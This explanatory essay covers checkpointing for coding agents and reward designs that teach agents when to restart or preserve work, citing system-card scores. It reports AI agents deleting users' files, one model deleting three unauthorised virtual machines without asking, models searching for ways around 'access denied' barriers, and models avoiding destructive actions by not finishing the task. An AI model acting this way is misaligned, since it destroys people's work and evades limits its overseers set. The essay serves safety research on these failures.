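If a save takes 1 minute and a failure comes every 200 minutes, the best interval between saves is $\sqrt{2 \times 1 \times 200} = 20$ minutes. Saving and redoing lost work then each take 5% of the time, or 10% together. Saving every 5 minutes or every 80 minutes would waste about 21% of the time, nearly all of it on saving in the first case and on redoing lost work in the second.

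A coding agent can usually save much faster than that, because a snapshot needs to store only changed files. If a save takes one second and failures are as frequent as before, the best interval is about two and a half minutes. An agent may take only a few steps in that time, so saving at every step, as AgentRewind does, comes close to following the rule. Saving once per prompt is far too infrequent when a prompt keeps the agent busy for three hours.

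The rule assumes that a failure is noticed immediately, so that the latest checkpoint is always good. This is true of a crash, but a wrong edit, a damaged configuration file or a mistaken diagnosis may go unnoticed while the agent keeps saving. Suppose an agent damages a file at 10:00 and a test reveals it at 11:30. If the agent saves every 20 minutes, the four or five checkpoints made in between all contain the damaged file, and a tool that keeps only the latest one would restore that file.

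If errors stay hidden for up to a time $D$, the tool needs to keep at least

$$k = \left\lceil \frac{D}{T} \right\rceil + 1$$

checkpoints to be sure that one of them is clean. For a delay of 90 minutes and an interval of 20, that makes six. The delay adds $D$ to the work that each failure destroys, but it adds the same amount whatever the interval is, so the best interval stays at 20 minutes. Saving more often doesn't help with a hidden error. Only keeping older checkpoints does.

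An agent can also run the tests before each save and keep the checkpoint only if they pass. If the tests take a time $V$ and catch every error, the latest checkpoint is always free of errors. But an error stays hidden until the next test, so the agent loses a whole interval of work instead of half of one. The waste becomes $(C+V)/T + T/M$, and the best interval is $\sqrt{(C+V)M}$. With a one-minute save and seven minutes of tests, that is 40 minutes.

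Tests don't catch every error, though, and some errors aren't in the files. In the Matplotlib run that Shen and colleagues measured, the agent went wrong at step 6, long before it edited any code. Returning to step 20 would have restored good files along with a conversation that already contained the wrong diagnosis.

Keeping every checkpoint is rarely practical over long periods. Saving one every 20 minutes would produce 2,160 in 30 days. A common compromise is to thin out the older ones so that the gaps between them roughly double with age. About a dozen checkpoints then cover the same 30 days. A user who discovers a hidden error may have to go back up to about twice as far as necessary, but a clean copy still exists. A fixed limit on the number of checkpoints can cover less time than expected. If a user sends Claude Code a prompt every three minutes, its 100 checkpoints reach back only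 five hours.

Checkpoints also can't help if the agent deletes them. The developer who lost 48,218 files had kept the project's history in the same folder as the project, and one script damaged both. Gemini CLI keeps some of its checkpoint data in the user's home folder, where the delete command in the reported incident ran. A sandbox can limit which files a command can reach, but Antipov notes that Claude Code's built-in sandbox doesn't work on Windows without an added Linux layer. A copy on another machine is safer, in an account where the agent can add files but can't delete them.

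## Can training make agents abandon work more wisely?

Backups limit the damage after an agent deletes the wrong thing. Training might make such deletions less likely and improve the agent's judgment about when to abandon a run. Developers train agents partly through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many tasks, a grader scores each attempt, and an algorithm makes the model more likely to act as it did in the high-scoring ones. So what the agent learns about starting over depends on what counts toward the score.

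### What a reward for the final result teaches

Suppose the grader gives 1 for a solved task and 0 for anything else. At step 40, the agent's expected reward is $V$ if it continues and $R$ if it starts over. An agent that maximizes this reward restarts exactly when $R$ exceeds $V$, which is the right rule if success is all that matters. In principle, ordinary reinforcement learning therefore doesn't bias the agent toward restarting or continuing.

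In practice, training gives the agent only a weak signal about when to restart. Many methods give every step of a successful run the same credit, including a needless restart. Suppose the chance of success from some point is 0.3 if the agent continues ($V$) and 0.5 if it restarts ($R$). Individual outcomes vary so much that it takes about 46 continuations and 46 fresh attempts before the expected gap is twice its standard error, yet even two training runs rarely reach the same point. And if the agent never restarts during training, the algorithm has no restarts to reward.

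The reward also leaves out everything the grader doesn't check. *KLong* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) trained an agent for very long tasks in sandboxes that are destroyed after one use. If an agent deletes a file there that no grader needs, it loses only the step it used to delete it.

A sweeping cleanup command might raise the chance of solving a task by one percentage point but have a 1% chance of erasing a file its owner values as much as 50 solved tasks. Running it on the owner's computer would lose the equivalent of 0.49 solved tasks on average ($0.01 - 0.01 \times 50$), but running it in a disposable sandbox would gain 0.01, so training there would reinforce it.

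This argument is about incentives, and there is little direct evidence for it. A proper test would train two copies of a model, one in disposable environments and one in environments where losses carry over to later runs, then compare what they delete. Neither Liu and colleagues nor OpenAI, whose training comes closest to addressing the problem, describes such a test. The argument is also limited because an agent that deletes files the task needs will fail and lose its reward.

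OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) suggests that some careless behavior may also come from models wrongly believing they are in a toy environment. An agent that has learned to be careful on real computers might still delete real files because it thinks they are fake.

### Training agents to leave users' files alone

OpenAI's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025) reports that Codex models were more likely to attempt destructive actions when they came across edits a user had made during the run. This fits the argument about incentives, since there are no user edits to lose in a sandbox without a user, but the card doesn't identify the cause.

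To fix this, OpenAI added a simulated user to the training. This "user model" made conflicting edits while the agent worked, and the agent earned a reward if it didn't revert them. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (2025) describes the same training for the next model. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) also describes a prompt in the Codex command-line tool that has the model ask the user about conflicting edits before it proceeds.

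OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) describes a second kind of training that is closer to a restart. After a long run, the agent had to undo its own changes while leaving the simulated user's work in place. The table combines scores from that card and OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026). All scores range from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

| Model | Avoids destructive actions | Undoes its own work perfectly | Preserves the user's work while undoing |
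|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Codex | 0.66 | Not reported | Not reported |
| GPT-5.1-Codex | 0.70 | Not reported | Not reported |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 0.75 | Not reported | Not reported |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 0.76 | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 0.88 | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 0.86 | 0.18 | 0.53 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.90 | 0.52 | 0.57 |

It is hard to tell how much of the rise in the first column comes from training with the simulated user. The score had already risen from 0.66 to 0.70 in models for which OpenAI describes no such training, and it rose by about as much in the first model that had it. The largest jump, to 0.88, came when OpenAI also changed the prompt for a new model. OpenAI later acknowledged that it had tested earlier models with extra prompting meant to keep them from overwriting things.

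The other two columns matter more for restarts. GPT-5.3-Codex scored 0.88 on avoiding destructive actions, but only 0.08 on preserving the user's work when it had to undo its own. Undoing is harder because the agent has to remember which changes were its own, and compaction may have removed part of the record. Training on this task seems to have helped, although the models changed in other ways too, and GPT-5.5 still scored only 0.57 on these deliberately difficult runs. If the agent at step 40 shares a folder with a user who is also editing, it would be safer to start over in a separate copy than to revert its diff by hand.

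An agent can also avoid destroying anything by doing nothing, so for GPT-5.6 OpenAI added a combined score that requires the agent to finish the task and leave protected changes alone. The flagship version, Sol, scored 0.83 on avoidance but 0.44 on the combined score, and GPT-5.5 scored 0.88 and 0.44. About half of the runs that left protected changes alone therefore failed at the task. If a trainer rewarded avoidance alone, the agent might learn to stop whenever a file looked unfamiliar.

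Training an agent to be persistent may make it less likely to abandon work wisely. OpenAI found that Sol rarely took actions a user would strongly object to, but did so more often than GPT-5.5, and suspects that Sol's greater persistence is part of the reason. The effect could be stronger when the system prompt urged the model to keep going. In one case, a user had authorized Sol to delete three virtual machines. Sol couldn't find them, so it chose three others without asking, killed their active processes and removed working copies of code, possibly including uncommitted work. An agent that gave up more readily would have reported that the machines were missing.

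OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes training Astra, Sol's successor, to be careful with consequential actions and to follow a policy on when to ask for approval. In simulated office tasks built to invite mistakes, 2.9% of Sol's runs without such a policy ended in a destructive action, compared with none of Astra's. Sol's rate also fell to zero when its instructions included the policy, so on these tasks the instruction worked as well as the new training.

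Another OpenAI test measured whether the models stopped at barriers such as "access denied" errors. At the highest reasoning effort, Sol looked for a way around the barrier in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. OpenAI built this test after it had finished training Astra, so Astra can't have been trained on it. But a model that stops at barriers may still fail to recognize that an approach is hopeless when nothing blocks it.

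Anthropic tracks a broader problem. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a set of notes on the company's Claude Mythos Preview, defines an action as "reckless" if it ignores explicit or commonsense safety constraints. The category includes deceptive actions as well as destructive ones, so it doesn't correspond to OpenAI's scores for lost edits.

Backups are still necessary after any of this training. Willison (2026) quotes OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux on a handful of reports that GPT-5.6 had unexpectedly deleted files. Sottiaux said this happened most often when the model tried to set up a temporary folder without a sandbox and deleted the user's home folder by mistake.

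### Learning from runs too long to finish

Long tasks pose a different training problem, because the reward may arrive many hours after the decision to continue or start over. KLong, an open model with 106 billion parameters, was trained in two stages, mainly on reproducing machine-learning papers, a task that can take about 12 hours.

In the first, KLong learned to imitate recorded runs by Claude Sonnet 4.5. The runs were too long for KLong's context window, so Liu and colleagues cut them into overlapping pieces. Each piece began with the task and the steps in which Claude had read the paper, followed by a later stretch of the run. KLong had to predict the recorded actions in that stretch, so it practiced continuing a half-finished project without seeing all the earlier steps.

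This raised its score on PaperBench, a benchmark that tests reproducing research papers, from 38.6 to 55.9 out of 100. The average number of turns per run rose from 115 to 733. What the model learned about abandoning work depends on what Claude did in the recordings. Liu and colleagues kept runs that scored well, but don't report how many of them included a restart. If few did, imitation would mostly have taught the model to continue with its existing work.

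The second stage was reinforcement learning with time limits of two, then four, then six hours. When time ran out, a judge model scored the code as it stood. Unlike a reward for success alone, this score penalizes agents for discarding work, because an agent that wipes its code ten minutes before the limit is judged only on what it writes in those ten minutes.

The time limit also affects which restarts training favors. Suppose an agent gains 4 points an hour with its current design and would gain 6 with a better one, but switching after the first hour means starting again from zero. With a two-hour limit, the agent ends with 8 points if it continues and 6 if it restarts. With a six-hour limit, it ends with 24 points if it continues and 30 if it restarts. An agent trained only on short runs could therefore learn to avoid restarts that would raise its score in longer ones.

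KLong's average score rose to 57.3, 58.7 and 62.6 as the limits grew. Gains on other tasks were small. The model solved 314 of the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified, up from 304 after the imitation stage alone, and 8 of 48 hard command-line tasks, up from 7. Liu and colleagues measured scores, time and turns, but not whether the agent chose better moments to restart. They also blocked the agent from using the tool to end a task early, so some of the persistence came from the harness.

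### Training from the middle of a run

A trainer could get a much clearer signal about the decision at step 40 by saving the run there and resuming it several times. In 2018, Tim Salimans and Richard Chen used saved states to train an agent on the video game Montezuma's Revenge. The agent started near the end of a recorded human game and moved to an earlier starting point each time it could match the human's score. Each stage was short enough for the agent to learn the important decisions from the reward.

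In *VinePPO* (2024), Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues applied a related idea to language models solving math problems. They paused a solution at intermediate steps, had the model finish it several times from each point, and credited each step with the change in the average result. This change in continuation value is the same quantity Shen and colleagues measured in failed coding runs. The method improved accuracy, but the saved state in a math problem is only text. A coding agent's state also includes files and processes, which are harder to restore exactly.

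Training an agent to choose when to restart requires both resumed runs, to measure the value of continuing, and fresh attempts, to measure the value of starting over. The fresh attempts must get only the steps that remain. Giving each one a full new budget would overstate $R$ and teach the agent to start over too often.

The choice of saved states also affects what the agent learns. If they all come from successful runs, continuing will usually look best, and the agent gets little practice at leaving a bad position. Using only states from failed runs may make restarting look better than it is, so a realistic mixture would include both.

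KLong's training also resumes runs from the middle, but does so to keep machines busy. While the judge scores one batch, idle machines start runs for the next, and any unfinished runs continue in the following round. This doesn't compare several continuations from the same point.

A trainer can instead reward models for recovering from mistakes. In 2024, Aviral Kumar, Vincent Zhuang and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained models to answer a question, then answer it again. When rewarded only for correct answers, the models tended to give their best answer first and barely change it. The researchers therefore added a bonus when the second answer improved on the first, and a penalty when it got worse. On a set of math problems, second answers went from 11.2 points less accurate than first answers to 4.4 points more accurate. This method trains models to choose between keeping and replacing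 an answer, but the old answer stays in view and nothing is deleted.

Robotics researchers studied learned resets well before coding agents existed, because somebody had to put the robot back by hand after each attempt. In *Leave no Trace* (2017), Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues trained one policy to do the task and another to return to the starting state. The second policy took over when it predicted that it might soon be unable to return, which reduced manual resets in simulated tasks. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) penalized agents in small grid worlds for making other states harder to reach, and Grinsztajn, Ferret and colleagues (2021) trained agents to estimate whether an action could be undone. Disposable containers later made resets very easy in the training of coding agents. Resets become difficult again when such an agent works on a real computer, so AgentRewind and similar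 tools save states instead of teaching the agent to restore them.

### Pricing discarded work

A reward could charge the agent for work it throws away, but the size of the charge is easy to get wrong. Suppose a solved task is worth 1. At step 40, the agent's diff would be worth $w$ to the user if the run failed, because somebody could build on it. Suppose also that a restart deletes the diff, and that a failed new attempt leaves nothing useful. The expected values are

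$$\text{continue: } V + (1-V)w, \qquad \text{restart: } R.$$

The correct penalty for deleting the diff is therefore $(1-V)w$, the value of the old work multiplied by the chance that the user would have needed it. With $V = 0.2$ and $w = 0.1$, the penalty is 0.08. Suppose instead that the trainer gives a reward of 1 for success and subtracts a fixed penalty for the deletion, and that a fresh attempt would succeed 40% of the time.

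| Charge | $R$ must exceed | What the agent learns to do | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | Restart | 40% |
| 0.08 | 0.28 | Restart | 40% |
| 0.50 | 0.70 | Carry on | 20% |
| 0.80 | 1.00 | Carry on | 20% |

A trainer might set the penalty for restarting at 0.50 because half the tests pass. That would halve the agent's chance of success by teaching it to continue with a failing approach. With a penalty of 0.80, the agent gains nothing by restarting even if a fresh attempt is certain to succeed. Setting no penalty does less harm in this example. If $R$ were 0.25, the agent would restart when it should carry on, but this would lose only 0.03 on average.

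A penalty for each discarded step would be worse. At 0.01 per step, restarting at step 40 requires $R$ to exceed 0.60. If $V$ is still 0.2 at step 70, $R$ must exceed 0.90, even though a fresh attempt would have only 30 steps. The agent would become less likely to restart the longer it had been stuck, so training would instill the sunk-cost behavior that experiments have mostly failed to find in current models.

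Charging for lost progress doesn't have to cause clinging if the agent earns the charge back. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell showed in 1999 how to add such rewards without changing the best policy. The trainer gives each state a score $\Phi$, for instance the share of tests that pass, and adds the change in that score to the reward at every step:

$$F_t = \Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t).$$

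An agent loses 0.5 when it deletes code that passes half the tests, and gains 0.5 when it gets them to pass again. If the score is set to zero when the run ends, the added rewards from step 40 onward total −0.5 whether the agent continues or restarts, so the choice again depends on $V$ and $R$. The added rewards give the agent more frequent feedback, and it can't gain reward by breaking tests and then fixing them. But because their total is the same either way, they can't make the agent account for a real loss.

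For the agent's own edits, a better approach is to charge for destroying work and let the agent avoid the charge by saving a copy. If the old diff survives as a patch, it is still there when the new attempt fails. The agent should then restart when

$$R + (1-R)w > V + (1-V)w,$$

which reduces to $R > V$ as long as the partial work is worth less than a solved task. In the example, restarting with a saved patch is worth 0.46, compared with 0.40 for restarting without one and 0.28 for carrying on. The reward would have to check that the copy works, or the agent could avoid the charge by leaving broken code in a folder.

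Training should penalize an agent differently for discarding a user's file. The user loses the file whether or not the new attempt succeeds, so the penalty should equal the file's full value even when the agent solves the task. OpenAI's reward for leaving a simulated user's edits alone is a step in this direction, although it covers only one kind of loss.
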